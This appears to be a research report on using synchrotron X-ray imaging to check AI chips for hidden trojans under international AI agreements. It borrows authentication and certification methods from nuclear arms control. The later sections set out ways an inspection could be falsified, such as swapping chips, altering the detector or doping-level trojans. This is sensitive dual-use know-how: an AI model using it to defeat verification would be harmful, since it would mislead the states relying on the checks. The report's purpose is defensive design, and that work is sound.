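# Trusting the X-ray imaging facility when rival states inspect each other's chips

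## How X-rays are used to check a chip, and why rival states would do it

X-ray imaging maps the circuitry inside a computer chip without grinding the chip apart. Physicists send a narrow X-ray beam through the chip from many positions and angles, and a computer uses the scattered X-rays to reconstruct the metal wiring in three dimensions. The most detailed images come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped accelerators whose electrons emit very bright X-rays. Chip companies want these images to find manufacturing faults, and governments might one day want them to check that a rival's chip contains only what the rival says it contains.

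Rival states would inspect each other's chips to verify an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) offers one answer to how the United States and China could each check that the other is keeping to a bilateral deal. Several of the methods it describes rely on hardware. For instance, an accelerator (a high-performance chip for training or running AI models) might report its own location, or a secure processor beside it might record what it computes. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips that report their location are useful only if the manufactured chips contain the correct mechanisms and resist tampering. A state may have to rely on a verification chip (one whose readings are used to check compliance) even if it trusts neither the company that designed it nor the factory that made it.

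### Hidden circuitry and the proposal to scan for it

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It can be tiny and stay inactive until it receives a particular signal, so the chip may pass every ordinary test. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) gives the example of a secret kill switch. In a verification chip, a trojan would more likely omit some of the work from the log or let the chip's designer read data it should not see. Any check for trojans involves an owner, the state whose chip or design is inspected and whose secrets are at stake, and an inspector, the state that needs a true answer about the chip.

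*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that the inspector scan a random sample of the chips and check two things. The layout in the silicon must precisely match the claimed layout file, which is the chip's reference design. The claimed layout must also correspond to the claimed netlist (the list of logic gates and the connections between them), with no analog parts slipped in. Sampling limits the amount of scanning, and choosing the chips at random stops the owner from steering the inspector towards clean ones. Sampling statistics determine how many chips the inspector needs to scan.

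Much research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest and the factory is the suspect, so it treats any departure from the reference design as suspicious. Baker and colleagues also consider the harder case, usual between rival states, in which the inspector does not trust the designer either. A perfect match between chip and design then proves only that the factory built what the designer drew, including any deliberate backdoor. The inspector therefore has to examine the design as well, and better microscopes will not help with that. Baker and colleagues rate delayering, scanning and circuit verification all as technically ambitious if the inspector wants strong assurance at a reasonable price and speed. They also list checking whether a scanned layout matches the hardware's source code as an open research problem.

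The need to scan a chip is greatest, in their account, when the hardware comes from suppliers the inspector does not trust and the state under inspection operates it. The inspector may be able to skip the scan for a device it owns, such as a tap on a data centre's network, by buying from a supplier it already trusts. Scanning could also expose a designer who understates a chip's performance to make a data centre appear to have less computing power than it has, because the inspector could work out from the circuitry how many operations the chip can do per clock cycle.

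Baker and colleagues mainly have in mind delayering, in which technicians strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope rather than an X-ray one. *SoK*, a review by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the steps. Technicians usually dissolve the plastic package in acid. They often sacrifice one chip, cutting straight through it to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of. They then etch, mill or polish the layers away one at a time and photograph each in overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together, stacks the layers, labels the wires and transistors, and traces the connections to recover the netlist.

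A speck of dust can hide a feature, and uneven etching can eat away part of a layer before anyone has photographed it. Good results therefore require several copies of the same chip, and people still have to correct the software's labelling by hand. Published work also lags well behind the industry. Most of the papers that state a chip generation deal with ones introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover the generation that followed and none cover the newest, so Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current chips cannot be properly verified. Their conclusion is based on open research, but they also note that these methods are used in practice mostly by national security bodies and specialised firms, which may be able to do more than they publish.

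Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the inspection by working in parallel. For a chip with N layers, the inspector could take N copies, strip each to a different depth, and photograph all the layers at once. This uses up N chips and requires a great deal of equipment.

X-rays are useful for checking chips because they pass through the layers. Electrons do not travel far into the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so an electron microscope images only the surface. A second team can also repeat an X-ray scan, because it leaves the wiring in place. Once a team has polished a layer away, nobody can look at that layer again, and only the team's own photographs remain. Being able to repeat the scan is a further attraction for two states in a dispute, though this is an inference not found in these sources.

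### Ptychography and laminography

No existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest wires. Ptychography does without one. It is an imaging method that records overlapping X-ray diffraction patterns and computes the image from them. The beam has to be coherent, which means that its waves march in step, as in a laser pointer. The instrument moves the sample so that the beam lands on one spot after another along a precise grid, and the spots overlap. At each spot the wiring scatters the X-rays, the scattered waves interfere, and a detector some metres away records a speckled pattern. For scan position *j*, the recorded pattern is

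$$I_j(\mathbf{q}) = \left|\,\mathcal{F}\big[\,P(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_j)\;O(\mathbf{r})\,\big](\mathbf{q})\right|^2$$

Here *O*(**r**), the object, describes how much the chip weakens and delays the X-rays at each point **r**. *P* is the beam, shifted to the position **r**<sub>j</sub>. Their product is the wave that leaves the chip. The Fourier transform, 𝓕, turns that wave into the one that arrives at the detector, where **q** labels the direction of scattering. The detector counts photons, so it measures only the squared magnitude of the wave.

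That squaring keeps the wave's height but loses its phase (where it is in its cycle), so many different objects could have produced any one pattern. The overlap between spots supplies the missing information. The beam covers each patch of wiring several times, with different neighbouring patches each time, and the reconstruction of that patch has to fit all of the resulting patterns at once. Typically, the software starts with a guess at the object and the beam, computes the patterns that guess would give, compares them with the recorded ones, adjusts the guess and repeats until the computed and recorded patterns agree.

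The raw data are the diffraction patterns and position readings as the instrument recorded them, and nobody can see a wire in them. An image exists only after reconstruction, the calculation that turns the raw data into a three-dimensional picture.

Turning the sample and repeating the scan at each angle produces a three-dimensional image, much as in a hospital scanner. The first chip that Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues imaged this way was an Intel Pentium processor, bought from a local shop for about $50. They cut out a pillar ten micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) so that the beam could pass through it from every side. A whole chip is flat and perhaps ten millimetres across, so their X-rays, which penetrated only about 30 micrometres, could not pass through it edge-on.

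Laminography produces a three-dimensional image of a flat object by tilting and rotating it in the beam. The chip sits at a slant and turns about the axis perpendicular to its surface, while the stage shifts it sideways so that the beam reaches every part. In the Swiss experiments, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*, the beam met the chip at 61 degrees from the perpendicular. A ray at that angle passes through 1/cos 61°, or about 2.1, times the chip's thickness, however wide the chip is and whichever way it has turned.

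X-ray imaging is described as "non-destructive" in this literature because the wiring survives the scan, but the chip may not be usable in a data centre afterwards. Levi and Aeppli removed the packaging before scanning. Technicians would probably also have to thin the silicon behind the circuitry, since the penetration depth is about 30 micrometres and the silicon in an ordinary chip is hundreds of micrometres thick. Too much exposure to X-rays can also deform the chip.

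### Why it takes a synchrotron

Ptychography uses only the coherent part of an X-ray beam, and laboratory machines produce few coherent X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, a February 2026 paper on one such machine, puts the resolution of commercial X-ray scanners at 300 nanometres to one micrometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). But the wires in a leading processor are only tens of nanometres apart. According to the paper, which is about improving laboratory instruments, synchrotrons will always be ahead on both resolution and speed.

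Scanning a chip is slow even at a synchrotron. In 2019 the Swiss and American team published laminography results from the Swiss Light Source, near Zurich. A scan at a resolution of 19 nanometres over a region 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours, and a coarse scan at 500 nanometres over a square 0.3 millimetres on a side took 30 hours. Covering one square centimetre would take about 62,500 of the fine scans, or more than 400 years. Levi and Aeppli instead expect users to survey a chip coarsely and zoom in where it matters, and Baker and colleagues likewise suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. A module 0.2 millimetres square would need 25 fine scans, or about two months of beam time at the 2019 rate. This approach would miss a trojan that was outside the chosen region and too small for the coarse survey to detect.

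In 2024 a group at the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs the Swiss Light Source, imaged part of a chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. Because its beam wobbled slightly during each long exposure, the group took a burst of short ones instead. An algorithm sorted these by the beam's actual position and added together the ones that agreed. The sample was only a sliver less than five micrometres across, cut from a commercial chip with an ion beam, and recording the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, still judged the throughput too low for large-scale chip inspection. They proposed speeding up the imaging by exploiting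 the regular, layered way in which factories build chips.

A brighter beam might also shorten imaging times. The Swiss Light Source shut down for an upgrade that *SLS-2* predicted would provide about forty times more coherent light at these X-ray energies, so Physics Today reported that the 40 hours could in theory shrink to one. If the laminography times fell in proportion, the two months for that small module would become a day and a half. Nobody has shown this yet. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes entirely new optics at the beamline (one experimental station at a synchrotron, with its own optics, sample stage and detector). But as of July 2026, the Paul Scherrer Institute was still commissioning that beamline, had needed to postpone installing its mirrors, and could not yet give performance figures.

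### From chip to verdict

An inspection would have eight steps. Their order is based on the published experiments, with selection and transport added because an inspection, unlike an experiment, must start with someone else's delivery of chips.

1. Selection. The inspector picks the sample at random from the chips that the owner has delivered or installed.
2. Transport. The chips travel to the synchrotron, under some record and physical control that shows nobody has swapped or altered them (a chain of custody).
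3. Mounting. Technicians remove the package, thin the chip or cut out a piece, and fix it to the stage.
4. Exposure. The stage carries the sample through the grid of overlapping spots, at one angle after another, while instruments measure its position to within nanometres.
5. Detection. The detector counts the photons that reach each pixel and converts the counts to numbers.
6. Raw data. A computer stores the patterns together with the position readings.
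7. Reconstruction. Software computes the three-dimensional image.
8. Comparison. Analysts or their software lay the image against the reference design and decide whether the two match.

The last two steps involve more judgement than the list suggests. Reconstruction is faster if the software assumes that the chip follows the usual design rules, and *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* treats that regularity as prior knowledge that can cut both measuring and computing time. This is sensible for finding manufacturing faults, but an inspector looking for something that shouldn't be there would want to know how strongly the software biases the image towards what is expected. X-ray facilities are also starting to use trained models. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, a system called SYNAPS-I reconstructs images from diffraction patterns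 in real time, according to ASNT's *Radiographic Testing*. In a trial there, first reported in October 2026, an AI agent used live images of a semiconductor chip to choose where the beam should go next, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026).

The main public demonstration of comparing an X-ray image with a chip's design file is modest. Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest layer of wiring, without changing the chip, and compared the altered file with the X-ray image. The flaw was "immediately obvious". That is encouraging about resolution, but the testers knew where the flaw was, and they checked one layer of a small region, which is far less than a whole accelerator. Real chips also differ from their design files in harmless ways. The team's earlier images of the Pentium showed imperfect joints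 between layers and rough edges on the copper. Somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch, and the owner and the inspector may want different thresholds.

### Which states have a suitable source

The United States and China each have a synchrotron X-ray source. The Department of Energy gave final approval to the $815 million upgrade of Argonne's Advanced Photon Source in early 2026, and Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026) calls it the brightest synchrotron X-ray source in the world. One of its new stations, PtychoProbe, looks well suited to imaging chips. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* describes an instrument designed to map areas of 10 by 10 mm in two dimensions and samples up to 3 mm across in three dimensions. Its intended uses include semiconductors, and it is due to open to users in mid-2026.

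China's counterpart is the High Energy Photon Source (HEPS) at Huairou, outside Beijing, which its builders also designed to be the brightest in the world. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *HEPS Achieve a Historical Milestone* reports that early experiments demonstrated very high brightness and coherence, the two properties that ptychography needs. Trial operation began on 3 December 2025. By the end of April 2026 the source had delivered 7,632.5 hours of beam to 295 projects, according to *高能同步辐射光源年内投入运行* (2026) in 北京青年报, a Beijing daily. *Call for First Round of General Proposals*, from IHEP, the institute that runs the source, gave June 2026 as the planned date for formal operation, but by the middle of that month the plan had slipped to some time before the end of the year. The user experiment that the Beijing daily describes measured stress in the wheels of high-speed trains. Imaging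 chips requires suitable instruments as well as a bright source, and the Swiss group has been building and refining its instruments for nearly 15 years.

Scientists have also done ptychography in several European states besides Switzerland. The MAX IV laboratory in Lund, Sweden, pioneered the ring design behind the current jump in brightness, and *First ptychographic X-ray computed tomography experiment on the NanoMAX beamline* reports three-dimensional work there. At Diamond Light Source in Britain, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in under three hours. *PtyNAMi* describes a ptychographic microscope at Germany's PETRA III ring. France has the SOLEIL synchrotron and also hosts the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, where Pacureanu, Thies and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic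 and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue*, imaged a piece of brain tissue that they also imaged in Switzerland. Most of this work did not involve chips, but it shows that many laboratories can use the technique. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports that every region with a significant chip industry has a synchrotron.

Washington and Beijing could therefore each use their own X-ray source. But if a chip were scanned at Argonne, Beijing would have to rely on files from an American laboratory, and Washington would be in the same position with a scan at Huairou. The published proposals do not address this problem. Baker and colleagues discuss the speed and expense of scanning and the problem of an untrusted designer, but not who runs the microscope or why the other side should believe the images. There appears to be no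 published design for an imaging facility that rival states would share. The nearest experience is in nuclear arms control, where inspectors have long had to rely on instruments inside the other side's buildings. Practitioners there distinguish authentication, which gives the inspector confidence that the equipment reports accurately, from certification, which gives the owner confidence that it does not leak secrets.

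## What each side must believe about the imaging facility

Authentication is how the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that what a monitoring system reports matches the true state of the item. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) takes that wording from a 2001 task force of the US Departments of Energy and Defense. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz) defines certification as how the owner becomes confident that the equipment is safe to use in the owner's buildings and will reveal no sensitive information beyond what the agreement covers. Brotz reduces both processes to the same test, which is that the equipment must do everything the parties agreed it should do and nothing else.

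The words have other meanings elsewhere. In computer security, authentication usually means checking a user's identity. The International Atomic Energy Agency has typically used it to mean checking that data are genuine, according to Kouzes and Fuller's *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001).

An instrument can be accurate and still fail authentication. The usual worry is a hidden switch, a feature that leaves the instrument working correctly until some signal makes it give a false answer. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) lists some signals an owner could use, such as the interval between two button presses, a number in a bar code, or the weight of the container. Ordinary testing would miss the switch unless the owner happened to send the signal during the test. The Swiss group showed that its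 microscope was accurate when it imaged a chip at 4 nanometres, but authentication would have to establish that the image an inspector receives shows the chip that was on the stage that day.

Trust in the chip is a further matter again, since even an honest image cannot rule out a backdoor in the reference design.

Authentication is still worth considerable effort. Geelhood and colleagues observe that if the inspector cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be much cheaper to believe the owner's statement about the item than the owner's statement about the equipment. If the inspector does not trust the laboratory, two months of scanning there would add expense and still leave the inspector relying on the owner's word.

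### Who runs the facility

Suppose China owns the chip and the United States inspects it. If the chip is scanned at Huairou, Washington has to worry about a false pass, in which the laboratory supplies a clean image of a chip that contains a trojan. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers the equivalent threat in nuclear inspections. It assumes that the owner has a state's resources, a strong incentive to cheat and physical access to the equipment, and could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

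If the scan takes place at Argonne, Beijing has to worry that the laboratory will keep the images and learn the design, and that Washington will report a trojan that does not exist. Certification, in the sense used here, covers leaks and safety but not false accusations. That makes sense for warheads, because the equipment sits in the owner's building and the owner usually operates it. An owner whose chip is in a foreign laboratory would need to authenticate the equipment as well as certify it. This is an inference, since in the nuclear literature, only the inspector authenticates equipment.

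Nuclear negotiators seldom had a choice of site. Kouzes and Fuller write that, for sensitive items, the owner would most likely supply and run the equipment while the inspector watches. Chips are small and harmless enough to post abroad, so rival states could choose either side's synchrotron. Either choice gives one of them an advantage. In *FPGA Authentication Methods*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2017) note that the side supplying the equipment generally starts with more confidence in it, and the other side has to build up its own.

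Buying the components from a third country would not help much. Brotz counts equipment as belonging to the last party that had sole control of it, even if that party bought it off the shelf. By that rule, a beamline at Argonne is American equipment, whoever made the detector.

According to MacArthur and colleagues, the owner wants total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in the answer. They see two ways this imbalance is offset. Either side can veto the design of the equipment, and most treaties are reciprocal, so an owner who abuses its position today will be the inspector at the next visit. Reciprocity would restrain rivals less if one of them made nearly all the chips being inspected. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, and they do not address the case in which one side does not.

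Other states may have to believe the result too. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, concerns monitoring systems that must inform the inspector "and perhaps third parties" about a violation, when the owner and the inspector are both "presumed deceitful". An inspector that finds a trojan might want its allies to impose sanctions, but the owner would say that the inspector had forged the image or planted the chip. The inspector could say that its own engineers had examined the detector and found it sound, but the allies would have only its word for that. To persuade outsiders, the facility would need records that neither state could have altered alone, which is more than the two states need to satisfy each other.

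### The problem of last access

Satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspector designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the owner then gets a chance to certify it. In other projects, the owner has built and certified the equipment and given the inspector a chance, often a very limited one, to authenticate it. But whoever examines the equipment in private can also tamper with it. If the owner's engineers open the detector after the inspector has checked it, the inspector can no longer rely on that check. If the inspector's engineers have it last, they could add a transmitter. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the equipment alone, a problem that MacArthur and colleagues present on a slide headed "Who gets it last?"

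Checking the equipment afterwards is also difficult. Once a device has measured a sensitive item, its memory may hold secrets, so the item's owner will not let the device leave. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, therefore rules out removing devices for examination after that point.

The Los Alamos proposal gets round this by using several copies of the equipment. It has six steps.

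1. Joint development. Engineers from both sides design the equipment together, and each side keeps an identical reference copy.
2. Certification. The owner examines several copies and satisfies itself that none of them leaks.
3. Random selection. The inspector picks one of the certified copies for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any left over go into storage as spares, under the seals of both sides.
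4. Examination at home. The inspector's engineers test their copy however they like and check that it matches the agreed design.
5. Functional testing. Both sides together test the copy chosen for the inspection, inside the owner's facility.
6. Use. They measure the item with it.

The owner is the last to examine the equipment alone, but it does not know which copy the inspector will use and which the inspector will take apart. Some simple probability shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the owner certifies *n* copies and secretly alters *k* of them, and the inspector takes *m* copies home. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home only good ones is

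$$P = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n-1}{m}}$$

If there are five copies and the inspector takes one home, the owner does best by altering two. It then has a 30 percent chance of cheating successfully and a 40 percent chance of giving the inspector the proof. If the inspector takes two copies home, the owner's best chance of success falls to 20 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume the engineers at home always find the alteration.

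Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication, but it depends heavily on chain of custody. The owner must guard every copy from certification onwards. After the selection, the inspector must guard both the copy it will use inside the owner's facility and the copy on its way home. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can be "cumbersome and expensive" when carried to extremes, and that nobody understands its practicalities well. An earlier project had tried out joint development only in part. MacArthur and colleagues also found the functional test hard to arrange. The inspector would like to include a sample whose identity the owner does not know (a blind control), but for a warhead detector that sample would be several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium in the owner's building. For the X-ray facility, it could be a chip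 with a known flaw, which would be far easier to carry in.

Vavrek and colleagues instead looked for signs of tampering after the owner has had the equipment. They ran a gamma-ray detector through 100 random combinations of settings, including false clock times, and recorded the results. Then they altered its software to duplicate a tenth of the counts between two and three in the afternoon, which would let an owner remove a tenth of the material from a weapon unnoticed. When they replayed the same settings, 38 of the 100 results exceeded their alarm threshold, compared with none on the unaltered system. They point out that this test would miss software that became active only when it detected plutonium, unless the test used plutonium too. By the same reasoning, a microscope programmed to falsify one particular circuit would pass a replay on any sample that lacked that circuit.

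### What New START allowed

New START, which limited the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, is one example of what rival states have agreed to. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses the treaty's expiry in February 2026, which left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* permitted neutron detectors only so that the owner of a missile or bomber could show that an object on it, declared to be non-nuclear, was non-nuclear.

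The inspector supplied the detectors unless both sides agreed, in the treaty's joint commission, that the owner would. The supplier first gave the other side one sample of each model to buy or examine, and the other side had 30 days to accept or refuse it. The supplier then delivered one to three sets to the airport or other point where inspectors entered the country. If the inspector supplied the sets, the owner's representatives had eight hours to examine them and could partly dismantle them, as long as the inspector's representatives were present and the examination did no damage. The earlier START treaty had allowed five days for this examination, under an agreement from its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Between inspections, the sets stayed in tamper-proof containers in a secure room that neither side could enter alone. When the inspectors arrived, they examined the containers,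 chose a set and spent up to four hours checking that it worked.

Under these rules, as in the Los Alamos scheme, the inspectors could choose between sets, and each side could study a sample in private. But the supplier chose the sample, so it proved little about the sets that arrived later. Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication under New START as mostly functional testing, with little or no check on whether anyone had tampered with the software in the counter.

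The two governments could accept this partly because the measurement was so simple. The owner's escorts measured the background radiation twice and took the average, *B*. They then measured the object twice, and it counted as non-nuclear if its average was no higher than

$$B + 4\sqrt{B}$$

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts the limit was 140. The margin is four times the typical random scatter in a count of that size. The electronic counter could do this arithmetic, but the owner could ask for someone to repeat it by hand. Nobody could reconstruct an image of a chip by hand.

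### Equipment that an inspector can understand

Geelhood and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote their guidelines for a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia. Russia was to build the measuring equipment, and American inspectors were to see little more than a pass or fail light. Under the guidelines, the hardware should be simple, made of identical modules, laid out so that a person can inspect it by eye, and limited to the functions it needs. The builders should also ground unused connectors, because a signal could come in through them, and remove unused memory, because someone could hide software there.

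The rules for software are stricter. The inspector should receive the complete source code, the compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run) and instructions for using them. The inspector's engineers then build the program themselves and check that the result is identical to what is installed. The program should preferably be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Geelhood and colleagues consider operating systems generally impossible to authenticate and would rather not use one. Kouzes and Fuller add that an older processor may be better than a faster new one with unneeded features. Tolk recommends buying components and compilers anonymously, so that an adversary cannot alter them in advance.

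A modern beamline departs from nearly all of this. It runs on general-purpose computers, which Vavrek and colleagues think unlikely to pass authentication and certification for use around warheads. It also needs far more software than a neutron counter to turn detector readings into an answer, such as the Swiss group's algorithm for sorting exposures. The trained model at Argonne would be harder still to authenticate, because an inspector who read its source code would learn little about how its learned parameters treat an unusual pattern of wiring. The inspector could avoid some of these problems by taking the raw data away and computing the image on its own machines, but it would still have to trust the data.

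Kouzes and Fuller describe five levels of authentication, from zero to four, and recommend level three for monitoring equipment. To reach a high level, the inspector has to state its requirements before anyone starts building. But the synchrotrons at Argonne and Huairou already exist, and neither was built for a rival's inspectors.

### Trying the Los Alamos scheme on a synchrotron

There appears to be no published attempt to apply the Los Alamos scheme to a synchrotron, so this assessment is inferred from how the instruments work. Building five copies of an accelerator ring so that a foreign government can take one away would be impractical. But Kouzes and Fuller note that random selection also works on components, and several parts of a beamline are small enough to copy and transport.

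| Part | Could the states copy it and take one home? | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator ring | No | Its operators could interrupt a scan or vary the beam as a secret signal |
| Mirrors and other optics | Rarely, since technicians align them in place | Changes to the beam |
| Sample stage and position sensors | Yes, at considerable cost | Alignment after installation |
| Detector | Yes | Hidden circuitry in its own chips |
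| Control and recording computers | Yes | Any later repair or software update |
| Power, cooling and network cables | Not usefully | Signals coming in and data going out |

The parts that nobody can copy are not the best places to fake an image. The ring supplies the X-rays, and its operators could easily ruin a scan, but they would find it very hard to shape the beam so that a chip with a trojan looked clean. The reconstruction estimates the beam along with the object, so a crude change to the beam would probably show up in the data. An owner who wanted a false pass would do better to swap the sample or alter the detector's output, so the two states could concentrate on the few metres between the sample and the recording computer and choose the equipment there at random.

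The detector is the hardest of those parts to verify. Photon-counting detectors of the kind used for ptychography contain custom chips that read out the pixels, and Geelhood and colleagues warned that custom chips may be harder to verify than programmable ones. If the inspector suspected a trojan in the readout chips, it would have to scan them with an X-ray microscope it already trusted, and it could use the one at home. Its engineers would have to put chips from the copied detector through the same slow examination as the chips under inspection, but only for the few detectors they took home.

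The scheme would also need adjusting if the scan took place in the inspector's country. The inspector's state would then control the building and have the last private access, so the owner should choose the copies at random and take some home to examine for features that could leak the images or add a trojan to them. Even if the detector passed, the laboratory's staff could still copy the files. Preventing this would take an information barrier, which lets out only an agreed answer, but MacArthur and colleagues point out that such barriers also hide the information an inspector would use for authentication.

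The two states might instead each provide part of the equipment. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, report that satisfying both sides at once was still a challenge after some 30 years of research, and that programmable devices make it harder. They propose a design in which one side provides a module that is especially important to it, along with a way for the other side to trust that module. At an owner's synchrotron, the inspector might provide the detector and the recorder, while the owner provided the beam and controlled the cables leaving the room.

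Even then, custody would be difficult at a working laboratory, because visiting scientists work next to the equipment. The two states would have to either reserve a beamline for inspections or install the sealed stage and detector each time, realign them to within nanometres, and remove them before the next visitors arrived.

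## How an imaging result could be falsified and what would expose it

A false pass or a false accusation could arise at any of the eight steps between selecting a chip and comparing its image with the reference design. Some would take deliberate fraud, but a damaged sample or a software error could be enough to cause others. Nobody appears to have published a step-by-step breakdown of these failures for chip inspections between rival states, so the entries in this table are inferences from how the instruments work.

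| Step | Possible false pass | Possible false accusation | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The owner steers the inspector towards clean chips | The inspector slips in a chip of its own | A random draw that both sides witness |
| Transport | Someone substitutes a clean chip | Someone substitutes an altered chip | Seals and a fingerprint of the individual chip |
| Mounting | Technicians mount the wrong part of the chip | Rough handling damages the wiring | Both sides watching, and a second look at the fingerprint |
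| Exposure | Operators skip a region | Radiation deforms the wiring | Position readings and a repeat scan |
| Detection | The detector hides a feature | The detector adds a feature | Tests with secret settings and known samples |
| Raw data | Someone removes a feature from the patterns | Someone adds a feature to the patterns | Overlapping patterns and a record fixed during the scan |
| Reconstruction | Software smooths a trojan away | Software creates a feature | A repeat calculation from the raw data |
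| Comparison | The tolerance is too loose | A harmless fault counts as a trojan | Trials on altered and unaltered designs |

### Swapping the chip

A scan is evidence only about the chip that was scanned. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, points out that existing methods examine either a sample that represents the chip in use or a chip that has passed through many strangers' hands on its way to a remote facility and back. The chip someone ends up using may therefore not be the one that passed the check. In one of Huang's examples, a chip is sent to the Swiss Light Source for ptychography, and an "evil courier" could swap it in transit unless the user carries it there and back in person.

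In an inspection between rival states, the courier would probably work for one of the two governments. The owner could send a clean substitute to the synchrotron, or the inspector could substitute a chip with a trojan added by its own engineers. Checks on the data would not reveal either swap, because the data would be genuine but come from the wrong chip.

After the sample passes imaging, the owner could swap the other chips in the batch. The inspector scans the sample to learn about those chips, and the scanned chip itself will probably never go into a data centre. The chain of custody therefore has to cover the whole batch, from the random draw until the chips go out of use, which is much harder than guarding one parcel.

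Seals are the usual way to protect a container. Machine Design's *High-Tech Seal Provides Another Level of Security* describes a seal about the size of a credit card, first developed for arms control and covered by a film containing a complex circuit. Tiny manufacturing defects make each circuit unique, and its electrical resistance changes if someone tries to lift or slide the film. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals undetected, so the inspector would also want a way to recognise the chip itself.

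A patent, *Component authentication using x-ray detectable unique features*, describes X-raying a component before transport and again on arrival, then comparing a unique internal feature in the two images. Good, Glass and colleagues (2024) expect future arms control treaties to need such identification for circuit boards, and they tried laser-generated ultrasound in *Laser Based Ultrasound for Verification of Circuit Card Assemblies*. For a chip that technicians are about to unpack and thin, the unique feature would have to be in the circuitry. The rough copper edges that Levi and Aeppli's team saw in the Pentium might serve, since they presumably differ from one chip to the next.

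The inspector would need to record this fingerprint at the owner's site, before the chip travels. Portable X-ray equipment is probably too coarse. Esch, Desimone and Lakis (2016), in *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool*, combined a 12-pound X-ray generator with a dentist's detector at Los Alamos. They could see a wire added to a circuit board and metal parts down to 20 micrometres, but no logic gates. They suggested subtracting an image taken before an inspection from one taken afterwards to show that nobody had changed the metal parts in a box, but thought it would be very hard to argue that the method could show that the original equipment met its specification. A finer instrument may be feasible, since Sandia National Laboratories' *X-Ray Phase Contrast Imaging* lists papers from 2023 and 2024 on nanometre-scale imaging of circuits with tabletop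 equipment.

Huang offers a cheaper check for the chips that nobody scans. Silicon is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuitry through the back of a chip already soldered to its board. This works only with packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed. The images have a resolution of one to two micrometres, enough to count the main blocks of a chip and measure a memory to within a few rows, but not to see individual gates. Huang would combine the camera with a self-test built into the chip, designed so that any circuitry able to fake the answers would be large enough to see. Inspectors might use this to check that the chips in a data centre still resemble the ones scanned at the synchrotron.

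Some trojans would produce a false pass even if everyone behaved honestly. Huang cites research on trojans that change only a transistor's doping, the impurities that control how it conducts. Such changes would be invisible to electron microscopes, infrared cameras and ptychography.

### Testing for a tampered detector

With the right chip on the stage, the detector could still report something else. The replay test by Vavrek and colleagues looks for this kind of tampering by running the same secret settings before and after the owner has had the equipment. Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector never gives exactly the same counts twice. They therefore compared each pair of gamma-ray spectra using

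$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j-p'_j)^2}{p_j+p'_j}$$

where *p*<sub>j</sub> and *p′*<sub>j</sub> are the counts in energy channel *j* before and after, and *J* is the number of channels, here 1,024. The result should be close to 1 if nothing has changed. A much larger value means that the spectra differ by more than chance would explain, and a much smaller one means that they are more alike than they should be.

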